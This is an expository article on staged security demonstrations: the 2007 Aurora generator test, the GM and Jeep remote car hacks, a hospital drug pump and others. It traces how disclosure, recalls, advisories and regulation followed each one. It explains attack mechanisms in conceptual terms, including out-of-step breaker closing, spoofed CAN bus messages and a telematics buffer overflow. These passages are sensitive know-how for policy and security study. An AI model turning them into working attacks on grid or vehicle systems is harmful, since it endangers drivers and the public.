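# Staged security demonstrations and the fixes they forced

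## What a staged security demonstration is, and how its effect can be judged

A staged security demonstration shows a hazard on real or realistic equipment, under controlled conditions, to prove that the harm is possible. In March 2007, US government researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory hacked into a replica of a power plant's control system and attacked a generator. A video that CNN obtained shows the generator shaking, smoking and stopping. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep from miles away. As far as anyone knows, no attacker had used either method before. Other researchers have staged similar demonstrations with heart implants, insulin pumps, voting machines and satellite navigation receivers.

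Some demonstrations preceded recalls, new laws or the withdrawal of an official approval, but almost nothing changed after others. Even when a fix comes after a demonstration, it may have had another cause.

### The terms, with a lock as the example

A hypothetical company sells an electronic lock for apartment doors that opens when the tenant's phone sends it a code by radio. The code never changes, so a stranger nearby with a cheap radio can record it and play it back later to open the door.

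The unchanging code is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. The standard handbook on vulnerabilities is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), published by CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of them since 1988. The guide counts design decisions as possible vulnerabilities alongside programming mistakes, which fits the lock, since somebody chose its fixed code. The radio and the steps for using it are the exploit, the working method that uses the vulnerability.

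A patch is a software change that removes or blocks the vulnerability. The company might send out an update that makes phones transmit more weakly, so that the stranger's radio no longer picks up the code from the corridor. This would be a narrow fix, because it blocks the demonstrated attack without changing the design that allowed it, and a stranger with a better antenna could still pick up the code. An architectural fix removes the whole class of attacks. Here the lock would send a new random number each time, and the phone would have to answer with a value computed from that number and a secret key, so an earlier recording would not open the lock. A retest, meaning a later attempt to attack the repaired system, would soon show which kind of fix the company had made.

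Suppose an engineer notices the flaw. She could publish an article arguing that anyone can replay a fixed code. She would be right, but the company could still reply that nobody has done it to this lock in a real building full of other radio signals. She could instead report the bug privately to the company, but then only the company would judge whether it is serious. Or she could buy the lock, mount it on a door and open it from the corridor while a reporter watches. Only the last of these is a staged demonstration. A burglar who does the same to a tenant's door has carried out a real attack on a victim.

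In practice the categories overlap, since a demonstration usually comes with a written report. The demonstration adds proof that the attack works under stated conditions, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try it. This is awkward for officials who normally count injuries. When the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its file on the Jeep, it had no complaints, crashes or injuries to enter. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) lists only the demonstration, under "Other".

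### Private, coordinated and public disclosure

The engineer must also decide whom to tell and when. In private disclosure, she tells only the maker and perhaps a regulator. In coordinated disclosure, she tells the maker first and the public later, on an agreed or announced date. In public disclosure, she tells everyone at once, so the maker may learn of the flaw from the news.

Disclosure terms are not used consistently. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* uses "private disclosure" to mean that a maker warns only its own customers. The guide also describes limited disclosure, in which the public learns that a flaw exists but not how to exploit it. CNN's broadcast of the generator video fits this category because the network agreed to leave out certain details at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. Many people still speak of "responsible disclosure", a phrase CERT/CC dropped because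 each side defined it to suit itself. Makers thought it was irresponsible to publish before a patch existed, while finders objected to how long makers took to produce one.

Supporters of secrecy argue that fewer attackers will learn of the flaw, while supporters of publicity argue that customers can protect themselves, buy something else or demand a repair. CERT/CC note that hardly any data exist on the results of non-disclosure, because the flaws stay hidden. A maker may also repair a flaw without mentioning it, which is called a "silent fix". The US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies advise against silent fixes in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), partly because customers are much less likely to install an update when nobody has told them what it repairs.

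Coordinated disclosure needs a publication deadline, and these deadlines are getting shorter. From 2021 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave makers up to 90 days to produce a patch and another 30 for it to spread. In November 2026 Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would instead publish 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists, with the limit falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Days later, the AI company Anthropic announced a similar cut in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports from January 2027 onward, it will give makers 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Both organisations say AI models now find vulnerabilities so quickly that someone else, possibly hostile, may well find the same flaw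 during the wait.

Deadlines like these suit software that a company can update over the internet much better than they suit a generator or a drug pump. Both policies allow for this difference. Silvanovich leaves open rare exceptions for hardware, and Anthropic will negotiate over critical infrastructure. Most of the hazards in the best-known staged demonstrations were in equipment that takes longer to fix.

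### Whose choices decide the outcome

CERT/CC lists the roles in an ordinary disclosure as finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. A slightly different set of roles is more useful for staged demonstrations. The demonstrator picks the target, the audience and the moment. The maker builds or sells the product and usually controls the software, so it decides whether there will be a patch. The operator runs the product day to day and has to install whatever the maker supplies; for the lock, this is the landlord. A regulator may be able to order a repair, or only to recommend one. The press decides how many people hear about the demonstration and how frightening it sounds.

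The parties in these roles cannot always fix the flaw themselves. The remedy for the flaw shown in the generator test was protective hardware that utilities had to install on the grid. According to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*, the Defense Department supported two utilities in a trial of that hardware while much of the industry resisted it. For some flaws, it is hard to identify the maker. CERT/CC published a notice that attackers can fool any classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories) trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that relied on it.

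### What each official response obliges someone to do

A recall binds the maker. Under the U.S. Code, if the regulator decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect. The section on *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* makes the repair free. A maker can also recall products without such a finding. FCA US, the Jeep's maker, recalled 1,416,376 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015) without conceding that they had a legal defect.

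A safety advisory is not normally binding. In 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of a flaw in a hospital drug pump. The hospital association AHA (2015) relayed the FDA's wording, which "strongly encourages" hospitals to switch pumps, but hospitals remained free to keep using the flawed one. In the electricity sector, some notices require more. According to ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert*, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issues advisories that need no response, recommendations that do need one, and "essential actions" that its board must first approve. Having to respond to a recommendation does not mean having to follow it. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* contrasts these notices with the sector's reliability standards, which are legally enforceable.

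A mandatory standard binds everyone in its scope from a given date, including makers whose products nobody has attacked in a staged demonstration. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires suppliers to maintain a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, as CISA and its partners point out. In decertification, an authority withdraws its approval to use a type of equipment. This first affects the operator, who must stop using the equipment and find an alternative. The maker loses sales but does not have to repair anything.

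### The main cases

The table gives only the outline of each case. Spoofing, in the 2012 row, means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine.

| Year | What the demonstrators showed | Who could fix it | First official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Commands to a control system can wreck a generator (the "Aurora" test) | Electric utilities, with protective hardware | Non-public advice to industry, June 2007 |
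| 2007 | University teams working for California can defeat the security of its voting systems | Makers; state and county election officials | State withdraws approval, then restores it with conditions, August 2007 |
| 2008 | A heart defibrillator obeys radio commands from a laboratory | Maker | No recall |
| 2010 | Researchers can take over the controls of a General Motors car | Maker | No recall |
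| 2010 | Firesheep, a free browser add-on, takes over other people's web accounts on open Wi-Fi | Website owners | No binding order |
| 2012 | GPS spoofing can mislead a small drone | Receiver makers; the US government, which runs the satellites | Hearing in the US House of Representatives, July 2012 |
| 2015 | Researchers can control a Jeep remotely | Maker; the cellular carrier | NHTSA asks for a recall, July 2015 |
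| 2015 | An intruder on a hospital network could change the dose from a Hospira drug pump | Maker; hospitals, by replacing the pump | FDA warnings, May and July 2015 |

The official response often began out of public view. For the generator test, a memo of 1 June 2007 called the chief nuclear officers of power reactors to a special meeting, months before the video reached television. The memo is in NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013), a set of documents released by the US nuclear regulator.

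### Did the demonstration cause the fix?

A demonstration caused a repair if, without it, the repair would have come later, been weaker, or not happened at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the demonstration, and there are usually other explanations for the repair. The maker may have already planned the change, or other pressure, such as a lawsuit, a big customer or a falling market, may have forced it. A real attack after the demonstration may also have prompted the repair when the demonstration had not.

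The effect of the Jeep demonstration has to be judged separately for each action the company took. FCA US (2015) wrote in its chronology for NHTSA that it had known of the flaw since January 2014, had put improved software into new vehicles from that July, and had offered owners an update on 16 July 2015, five days before the agency asked for a recall. If those dates are right, the public demonstration did not start the repair. It is much more likely to have turned an optional download into a recall. It is harder to tell whether it also hurried the download, because a company that expects bad publicity may act before it arrives.

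Hospira stopped producing its Symbiq drug pump because of "unrelated issues", according to an FDA notice quoted by Security Affairs. A reader who knew only that the FDA had issued a warning and that the pump had left the market would naturally connect the two. Given the FDA's account, the demonstration can explain only the advice to hospitals to move faster.

Coordinated disclosure makes the dates still less informative. The patch is supposed to be ready by the day of publication, so a fix that appears just before a demonstration may have resulted entirely from the demonstrator's private warning or had nothing to do with it. People also retell the demonstrations that had consequences and forget the rest, while a private report that worked may leave no public trace, so anyone who judges staged demonstrations by the famous cases will probably overrate them.

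No single kind of evidence solves all these problems, and the cases differ in the evidence they offer. Official files are best for establishing the order of events and the reasons officials were willing to put in writing, but the people who write them have interests. A company describing its conduct to a regulator knows that its words may be used in court, and FCA US was careful to say in its *Statement* (2015) that the recall "aligns with an ongoing software distribution". Answers given under legal compulsion deserve somewhat more trust. In September 2015, NHTSA (2015) demanded the company's reports on all its earlier security tests of the vehicles, with penalties of up to $7,000 a day for failing to answer fully.

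Comparing cases helps show what would have happened without a demonstration, which cannot be settled from files alone. The General Motors and Jeep demonstrations involved similar attacks, but what followed differed, and whatever the two had in common cannot explain that difference. However, two cases nearly always differ in several respects. With voting machines, one can compare jurisdictions where different authorities faced much the same evidence about much the same equipment. Their responses are good evidence about the authorities, though their budgets and election calendars differed too. With medical devices, one can follow how a single regulator, the FDA, responded to a long series of demonstrations over nearly two decades. But the law and the outside threat changed over the same years, so a firmer response to a later demonstration may have little to do with the demonstration itself.

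Measured adoption, such as the share of web traffic that is encrypted or the share of recalled cars that have the new software, shows how far a fix spread and when. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles as remedied by July 2017. A sharp jump just after a demonstration suggests that the demonstration had an effect, whereas a slow climb over years fits almost any explanation. Statistical studies can estimate the average effect of publicity, which no single case can do, by comparing repair times across large numbers of vulnerabilities. But the people who find flaws choose which ones to publicise, and most of the flaws in such samples are in ordinary software, where a repair costs far less than new hardware at a power station.

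Court records sometimes contain material no company would volunteer, such as internal messages and testimony under oath. They cover only the disputes that reached a court, which are likely to be the most hostile ones, and a settlement can end a case before the useful documents come out. Retests can establish that a fix holds, or that it was so narrow that the next researcher got around it, but they are almost no help in working out why the maker acted. A company may repair a product thoroughly for reasons unrelated to the demonstration, or respond to the demonstration at once with a patch that fails.

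## The Aurora generator test of 2007 in the official record

The generator test is unusually well documented. Congress held three hearings on it within a year, a regulator interviewed utilities about their response, and the government later released hundreds of pages of documents. These records show fairly clearly which changes the test prompted and which were already under way.

### How a switch can break a generator

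In a power station, an engine or turbine spins a heavy magnet, the rotor, inside coils of wire. Current on the North American grid alternates at 60 cycles a second, and every connected generator has to turn in step with it. Electrical forces keep the rotor in step by holding it back when it runs ahead and pulling it along when it lags. Operators bring a generator into step with the grid before they close the circuit breaker, the heavy switch that connects the two.

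The Aurora attack opens the breaker between a generator and the grid, then closes it when the two are out of step. While the breaker is open, the engine keeps driving the generator, which has no load and so speeds up. If it runs at 61 cycles a second against the grid's 60, it gains a full cycle every second and is 120 degrees ahead after a third of a second. The shock on reconnection depends on this angle. If the generator and the grid both have voltage V and differ by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is 2V sin(δ/2), which is zero when they are in step, V at 60 degrees and 2V at 180 degrees. When the breaker closes, this voltage drives a surge of current through the generator, and the much more powerful grid forces the rotor back towards being in step, twisting the shaft. Opening and closing the breaker repeatedly adds to the damage.

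Utilities guard against such accidents with relays, devices that monitor the current and open or block a breaker when something is wrong. Relays often wait a fraction of a second before acting so that harmless disturbances don't shut down the plant, and an attack can happen within that delay. Many relays are also digital and accept remote commands, so an intruder who gains access to one can operate the breaker.

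### A test for people who were not engineers

On 4 March 2007, a team at Idaho National Laboratory sent commands that opened a 27-ton diesel generator's breaker and closed it out of step until the machine failed. The test reportedly cost $2.8 million.

The engineers expected that result. Perry Pederson, who ran the control-systems security programme at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), described the planning in an account published in 2014 by Langner, a security consultancy. He had wanted a way to explain the danger to policy makers without technical training, and he took the proposal to the Secretary of Homeland Security for approval. He wrote that those who understood the physics "knew we were out to destroy a generator". Textbooks already described the danger of closing a breaker out of step. The test proved that computer commands could cause it, and produced a video that anyone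 could follow.

Pederson also called the hack "fairly trivial" for someone with the right engineering background and access to substation equipment. Both are major requirements, and the video doesn't show either.

### The private warning

The first official response was to warn the industry privately. The memo of 1 June went to the chief nuclear officers, and on 21 June NERC sent an advisory to other owners and operators of power plants and transmission lines. *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that May, says the advisory gave utilities 180 days to tighten remote access to their digital relays, train the staff who used them, protect information about them and seal unused ports. Utilities were also to prepare emergency steps, such as disabling remote closing of breakers, for use only if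 an attack seemed imminent. Later measures included a "superfast protective device".

The advisory was voluntary. DHS and the Department of Energy had NERC mark it "For Official Use Only", which limited what NERC could explain and to whom. NERC did not have a complete list of the companies it was supposed to warn. It relied heavily on trade associations to pass the advisory on, and many important companies received it several weeks late.

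### The video and the mandatory standards

CNN broadcast the video in September, and a House subcommittee whose members had already received closed briefings held a public hearing on 17 October. *To Secure the Electric Grid* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2009), the published record of the hearing, shows that the subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, and its senior Republican asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, to investigate how far utilities had carried out the recommended measures. At the hearing, a DHS official presented the response as a model of cooperation between government and industry, but Langevin said he had reason to believe that the industry had not fully carried out the measures.

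Three months later, on 18 January 2008, FERC approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid. The video did not produce these standards. In his statement to the May hearing, *Testimony of The Honorable Joseph T. Kelliher*, FERC chairman Kelliher (2008) says that NERC had submitted them in August 2006, seven months before the test. The industry had spent about three years writing them, and Congress had given FERC the power to approve and enforce such standards in 2005. FERC's review was also well advanced by the October hearing, since Langevin and his colleagues had already filed comments on it. The publicity may have affected the final stage, but nothing in Kelliher's account suggests that it did.

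The standards did not directly remedy Aurora either. They contained more than 160 requirements, covering areas such as staff background checks, network boundaries and recovery plans, and full compliance was not due until the end of 2010. They also gave utilities wide discretion, since a company could apply "reasonable business judgment", document its "acceptance of risk", or rely on a technical feasibility exception that spared it from replacing any equipment. FERC approved the standards but told NERC to remove the two quoted phrases and tighten the exception.

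A more serious weakness was that each utility decided which of its own facilities were critical and therefore covered. McClelland (2009), the head of FERC's reliability office, reports in *Testimony of Joseph McClelland* that when NERC asked for the results in December 2008, only 31% of the companies that answered had identified even one critical asset. The figure was 29% among owners and operators of generators, the machines that the Aurora test had shown to be at risk. Some of the companies that identified none may have had none, but plant managers had given Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, a less innocent explanation. In a case that Langevin put to FERC, a company had removed a plant's ability to restart without outside power because this was cheaper than complying with the standards.

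### NERC's 75 percent

At the October hearing, Langevin asked NERC how many utilities had acted on the advisory. David Whiteley, NERC's executive vice president, replied that about 75% of the transmission grid had taken appropriate action or was doing so, and he agreed that this was hard data. But NERC had not yet sent out a survey. The figure came from an email in which a NERC manager summarised ten voluntary submissions and some informal conversations, and it was the share of the grid owned by the companies he had contacted. The manager had kept no notes of the calls, and NERC later gave the committee copies of three submissions.

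The committee wrote to people who had attended a meeting in St. Louis where, according to NERC, some of these conversations took place. Representative Bill Pascrell said that none of the nearly 20 replies confirmed having discussed the measures with NERC, and he asked the subcommittee to consider holding NERC in contempt. NERC disputed part of this, because a few replies did mention such discussions. But it accepted in written answers to the House Committee on Homeland Security that Whiteley's testimony had been "inaccurate and misleading". In September 2008, Langevin repeated the charge before another committee but acknowledged that NERC had since corrected its testimony.

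NERC sent out its survey on 19 October, two days after the hearing. It had promised one in the June advisory and had settled the wording with FERC in August, but the manager held it back because he had no good mailing list. The hearing very probably prompted NERC to send the survey it had already planned.

### Two ways of counting compliance

For each measure in the survey, a utility could answer "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". The answers covered 133 companies, and NERC calculated that 94% of the applicable short- and medium-term measures were complete or in progress. About a third of all the measures were only in progress. The survey did not cover the long-term measures, and nobody checked the answers. Kelliher objected that the survey did not show which facilities a company meant, what it was doing to them, or when it would finish.

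On 23 October, less than a week after the hearing, FERC gave notice that it planned to make every registered company answer more detailed questions. Four trade associations, representing most of the companies concerned, objected that FERC might be unable to keep the answers confidential. FERC's staff decided that answering these objections would take too long and asked for voluntary interviews instead. From February 2008, they questioned a selection of large and small utilities, usually for six to eight hours each, about passwords, firewalls, outside vendors' access and the equipment.

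FERC's results looked very different from NERC's. By September it had examined 30 utilities and found that 23 were not in compliance with the advisory, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats* (2008). One utility had given itself ten years to carry out measures that the advisory scheduled for completion within 180 days. Another had never changed the default user names and passwords on the computers that controlled its systems.

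The two results might both be true, as Kelliher told Congress. NERC counted measures and gave full credit for work in progress, while FERC judged whole companies. A utility that had finished seven measures and barely started the eighth would score 100% in NERC's survey and could still fail FERC's review. But FERC's review was much better evidence of whether the generators were safe, and NERC's president, Richard Sergel, described FERC's work as the best information available.

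A sample of thirty companies is small, and FERC was asking Congress for new powers at the time, so it had a reason to stress the industry's failings. But whatever the true proportion was, the factory-set passwords are hard to explain away.

### Was the advisory too vague to follow?

The utilities complained, reasonably, that they had been told too little. Every company that FERC had interviewed by May 2008 asked for more information about how the attack worked and what would stop it. Kelliher reported that none of them had ignored the advisory, but they had interpreted the threat and the measures very differently. Sergel said that tight controls on the information had made it harder to explain the danger to the industry. Even Langevin, who had little patience with the utilities, criticised DHS for not providing more technical detail to support its test.

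This was a direct result of limited disclosure. The public saw the video, but many of the engineers responsible for similar machines did not get the analysis they needed to protect them. An engineer told to add a time delay to a relay will want to know how long the delay should be and whether it might stop the relay from clearing an ordinary fault. A wrong setting can cause a blackout without any attacker, so it was sensible for engineers to be cautious about an instruction that came without calculations.

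FERC acknowledged that the advisory had caused uncertainty but did not accept that better information would have been enough. Kelliher argued that voluntary measures always produce uneven results, which is dangerous on an interconnected grid. In September 2008, he told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the industry had made progress but had not mitigated the Aurora threat. The interviews partly support both sides. Missing engineering detail can explain why utilities chose different relay settings, but not a ten-year timetable or a failure to change default passwords, which requires no secret information.

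### FERC's missing powers

FERC could not order the repairs directly. Under the 2005 law, NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC can tell NERC to address a problem, but it cannot write or amend a standard itself. The ordinary process takes years because drafts go through public comment and an industry vote. NERC had an urgent procedure that was supposed to take 60 days, but it would also have made the weakness and the proposed fix public. The only other quick option was a voluntary advisory.

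Kelliher pointed out that Congress had designed this system for a different kind of danger, such as trees growing into power lines. He asked for two new powers. The first would let FERC immediately require measures against known vulnerabilities, including Aurora. The second would let it impose temporary measures against future threats, once the President or the Secretary of Energy had identified such a threat.

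A bipartisan draft bill would have granted both. Langevin supported it but wanted FERC to be able to act on a finding by an intelligence agency, without waiting for the President. Representative Mike Rogers, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, thought Congress was moving too fast and might duplicate work the intelligence agencies were already doing. The draft's supporters hoped for a committee vote within a week or so. In July 2009, McClelland was still telling Congress that FERC lacked the authority to protect the grid.

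NERC, meanwhile, had improved its own alerts by adopting the three levels described earlier and compiling a list of more than 1,800 owners, operators and users of the grid. The test showed how badly NERC needed both, but Sergel was only partly right to present them as lessons from Aurora. FERC had ruled on NERC's alert powers two weeks before the June advisory, and NERC had first compiled the list to enforce its mandatory standards.

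In October 2010, NERC used the new system to send a second alert about Aurora. This one was a recommendation, which companies had to answer but did not have to follow.

### Who installed the protection

The Defense Department had moved faster on hardware. It worked with a private company on a relay called the Rotating Equipment Isolation Device, which is meant to disconnect a generator before an attacker can reconnect it out of step. Pederson, in his account for Langner, says it went from idea to commercial product within months, which is unusually fast for government contracting.

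By mid-2008, Cooper Industries, the relay's manufacturer, had told NERC that the Defense Department was its only customer. Utilities were not necessarily indifferent. FERC told the House Committee on Homeland Security that they needed to test the devices first and that supplies were limited. Testing mattered because a relay could disconnect a healthy generator by mistake. Some companies also had no need for the relay. In NERC's survey, 32 of the 105 respondents said that none of the advisory applied to their facilities, often because they had no remotely accessible digital relays.

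The later trial at two utilities shows that the hardware reached the civilian grid, but gives little indication of how widely the device spread. Sales of one product would be a poor measure of how far utilities had reduced the risk, because they can also change the settings on their existing relays or cut off remote access to them. The compliance figures from 2008 are too early to settle the matter, and Pederson could not settle it in 2014 either, when he was still writing about places where the vulnerability "may yet exist".

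### The documents of 2014 and the argument over the danger

Pederson wrote his account because DHS had just released about 840 pages on the test in response to a request under the US Freedom of Information Act. The request concerned Operation Aurora, an unrelated attack on Google and other companies, and DHS seems to have confused the two. Pederson thought DHS might have released the pages deliberately, but a mix-up is the simpler explanation, and he noted that neither the request nor the official reply mentioned the Idaho test.

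The release gave the public material that DHS had restricted for seven years. Some people thought it would help attackers, while others thought it was overdue. Pederson hoped it would prompt utilities to re-examine their equipment.

The argument over whether the test had exaggerated the danger continued. Pederson complained that some people still called the test a fake, while others denied that the problem existed or said the industry had already solved it. The claim that the test was fake is weak, since the physics is standard and the generator did break. A more serious doubt is how much one wrecked generator shows about the grid. To cause a long blackout, an attacker would have to gain access to the right relay at each site, get past any protection installed there, and hit many large generators at about the same time. Officials told Langevin that the method would work against larger generators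 and could cause widespread, long-term damage. The test showed only that the method could destroy one generator under the conditions in Idaho, and it would take surveys and inspections to find out how many others were exposed.

### The emergency powers of 2015

In December 2015, more than eight years after the video, Congress created emergency powers over the grid in a highway funding law. If the President declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order utilities to take protective measures. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The law also protects sensitive grid information from public release, which Kelliher had asked for as well.

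The Aurora test was part of the case for these powers, but it is hard to say how large a part. The law came eight years after the test and also covers physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. McClelland was already citing pulses and storms in 2009 to argue for wider authority.

Congress granted a version of Kelliher's second request but gave the power to the Secretary of Energy instead of FERC. The Secretary can order a utility to disable remote control of its breakers in an emergency. Congress did not grant Kelliher's first request, a power to require repairs of known vulnerabilities before any emergency, so FERC still has to ask NERC for a standard if it wants a utility to fit a better relay.

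## Two car hacks compared: General Motors from 2010 and Jeep in 2015

Unlike FERC, which could not order utilities to fix the Aurora flaw, NHTSA can order a car maker to repair a safety defect. It had that power both times researchers took over a mass-market American car remotely. General Motors (GM) took nearly five years to protect its cars after a private warning in 2010. In July 2015, FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, filed a recall of 1.4 million vehicles two days after WIRED magazine reported the Jeep hack. The attacks were similar, so something else must explain most of the difference in response time.

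### How a phone call can reach the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, which control everything from the brakes and engine to the locks and wipers. They exchange messages over shared wiring called a CAN (controller area network) bus. This lets the radio get louder as the car speeds up, or the seat belts tighten when a computer predicts a crash. But any computer on a bus can send messages to the others, and an ordinary CAN message carries no proof of which computer sent it. The computer that controls the brakes may therefore act on a false command if the command has the right format.

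Many cars have more than one bus, but a few computers connect to several and can pass messages between them. One of these is often the telematics unit, which contains a mobile phone and calls for help after a crash. An intruder who takes over this unit from anywhere with a phone connection may be able to send commands to the brakes.

In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected to the internal network of an unnamed sedan and showed that they could stop the engine and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Critics objected that anyone who could plug a device into a car could just as easily cut its brake lines. The researchers called their work a wake-up call but told owners not to be overly concerned, because the attack took great skill and they knew of nobody targeting cars (*Experimental Security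 Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering, 2010).

The same group, including Checkoway and McCoy, answered the critics in 2011 with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, which described several ways to hack the car without direct access to it. The researchers altered a music file so that it played normally on a PC but sent commands to the car's network when played from a CD in the car. They also got in over Bluetooth and through a device that mechanics plug into cars.

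The attack with the longest range began with a phone call to the car's telematics unit, which converted audio tones into data, like an old modem. Part of the unit's software was written for messages of up to about 100 bytes. A longer message overflowed the memory set aside for it, which let the researchers run their own code. The unit was meant to check the caller's identity first, but a programming mistake made it accept certain wrong answers to about one in every 256 of its challenges, so a computer that kept redialling would eventually get through. The researchers also succeeded by dialling the car from an office phone and playing the attack into the mouthpiece from an iPod.

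To test whether one attacker could control many cars, the team took over two that were more than 1,000 miles apart, connected both to an internet chat channel and sent a single command. Both cars responded. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime, but the channel could relay other messages to the cars' internal networks, and the team had already shown that such messages could affect the brakes. In another experiment, they unlocked and started a car remotely, and an accomplice drove it forward and backward.

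Checkoway and colleagues found nearly all of the flaws at points where code from different companies met. Car makers bought finished components from suppliers and often had no access to the source code, the version of the software that programmers can read and change. This made flaws hard to find before a car went on sale and presumably no easier to fix afterwards. The researchers still wrote that many of the specific vulnerabilities "have or will soon be addressed", which was far too optimistic for the phone attack.

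### General Motors and the network block that leaked

The unnamed sedan was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala with GM's OnStar telematics unit. WIRED told the full story in September 2015. The researchers had privately warned GM and NHTSA in spring 2010 but gave their exploit code only to GM. They kept the car's model secret so well that even Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who later hacked the Jeep, believed it was a Chevrolet Malibu.

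GM fixed the flaws in later versions of OnStar, but cars with the eighth-generation unit remained vulnerable. Stephen Checkoway estimated that several million of these cars were still on the road. In 2011, GM had its cellular carrier, Verizon, block data connections from OnStar units to any server GM had not approved. This should have stopped the attack, which used a phone call to get in and then needed a data connection to download the rest of its code.

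The researchers soon discovered that about one in every 10 to 12 times they restarted the Impala, it registered with the network in a way that bypassed the block. They never fully understood why. An attacker who wanted one particular car would have had trouble using this gap, but one who dialled thousands of numbers could have attacked whichever cars were exposed. If all of two million affected cars behaved like the Impala, between about 170,000 and 200,000 would have been open to attack at any time.

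The researchers told GM about the gap within a few months of finding it. GM says it adjusted the block, but the researchers repeated the attack for television in 2012 and again in late 2014.

From November 2014 to early 2015, GM sent the complete repair to millions of cars as new software, using the same cellular link that the researchers had exploited. Owners did not have to do anything. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that each car would have to go to a dealer. Jeff Massimilla, GM's chief product cybersecurity officer, told WIRED that the company had found a way to update a system "not necessarily designed to do so". He also admitted that in 2010 GM had not been organised to deal with the problem.

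GM did not announce the repair, and in July 2015 Levin (2015) still wrote in *Fortune* that car makers could not yet send updates wirelessly. The lack of an announcement also makes it hard to tell why GM acted when it did. The updates began before the second television broadcast, in February 2015, and well before the Jeep demonstration. GM may have known that the broadcast was coming, but the dates fit equally well with Massimilla's explanation that the company had needed time to develop the means of updating the cars.

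### Jeep, from the first test to the recall

Miller worked for Twitter and Valasek for the security company IOActive. In 2013, they published attacks on a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, using a laptop connected to each car's data port. They could make the cars brake suddenly at high speed. They named both models and released their tools, along with the exact messages they had sent. Toyota replied that it was concerned with stopping wireless attacks from outside the car, and that it believed its systems were secure. Critics had made much the same objection in 2010.

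The pair then looked for a car they could attack remotely. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) explain that they compared the designs of many vehicles and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and plenty of computer-controlled driving features. They could also afford one. Its touchscreen radio, made by Harman, had a cellular connection and was wired to both of the car's buses. A second chip between the radio's main processor and the buses restricted what the processor could send, but it accepted new software without checking where it came from, so they reprogrammed it. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubted that they would have continued to the brakes and steering if the chip had made that check.

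When the Jeep was moving faster than 5 to 10 miles an hour, most of its computers ignored the more powerful diagnostic commands, so the attack could disable the brakes only at low speed. The steering computer switched off the parking assistance when it received conflicting messages. Valasek and Miller got around this by first silencing the computer that sent the genuine messages, which also worked only at low speed.

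FCA US already knew of a way into the radio. The dates below come from the chronologies of FCA US and of Valasek and Miller, and from NHTSA's file on the recall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A contractor testing security for FCA US finds that the radio accepts commands through an open communications port |
| July 2014 | FCA US starts closing the port in new 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek tell FCA US about the exposed service |
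| March 2015 | They report that they can send commands to the car's internal network, and will present their findings in August |
| May 2015 | They report that an attacker can get in over the cellular network as well as Wi-Fi |
| 14 July 2015 | A company committee approves free updates for older cars, with letters to all affected owners |
| 15 July 2015 | FCA US tells NHTSA about this plan |
| 16 July 2015 | FCA US releases the patch |
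| 20 July 2015 | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| 21 July 2015 | WIRED publishes its article; NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22–24 July 2015 | The cellular carrier, Sprint, blocks access to the port (the accounts differ on the day) |
| 23 July 2015 | FCA US files the recall |

For the article, the reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep on a highway outside St. Louis while Miller and Valasek attacked it from miles away (Hackett, 2015, *Wired Jeep hack*). They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

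The patch came before the public demonstration, as Stellantis North America's blog post *Unhacking the hack* (2015) stresses, but by then the company had known for four months that a demonstration was coming. Older cars had gone without a patch for eighteen months after the contractor's test. Their patch arrived about two months after Miller and Valasek reported the cellular route, and only weeks before the two researchers presented their work. Either the approaching publicity or the news that the flaw was much more dangerous could explain the timing, and Miller and Valasek were responsible for both.

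Sprint's block is better evidence that the article itself had an effect. It required nothing from owners, and Sprint finished testing it the day after publication. FCA US had known since May that attackers could get in through the network, and GM had tried a similar measure four years earlier. Sprint may have started preparing the block before the article appeared, but neither chronology includes this. FCA US wrote that the block had already removed the long-range risk when NHTSA asked for a recall, but by the company's own dates, the request came first.

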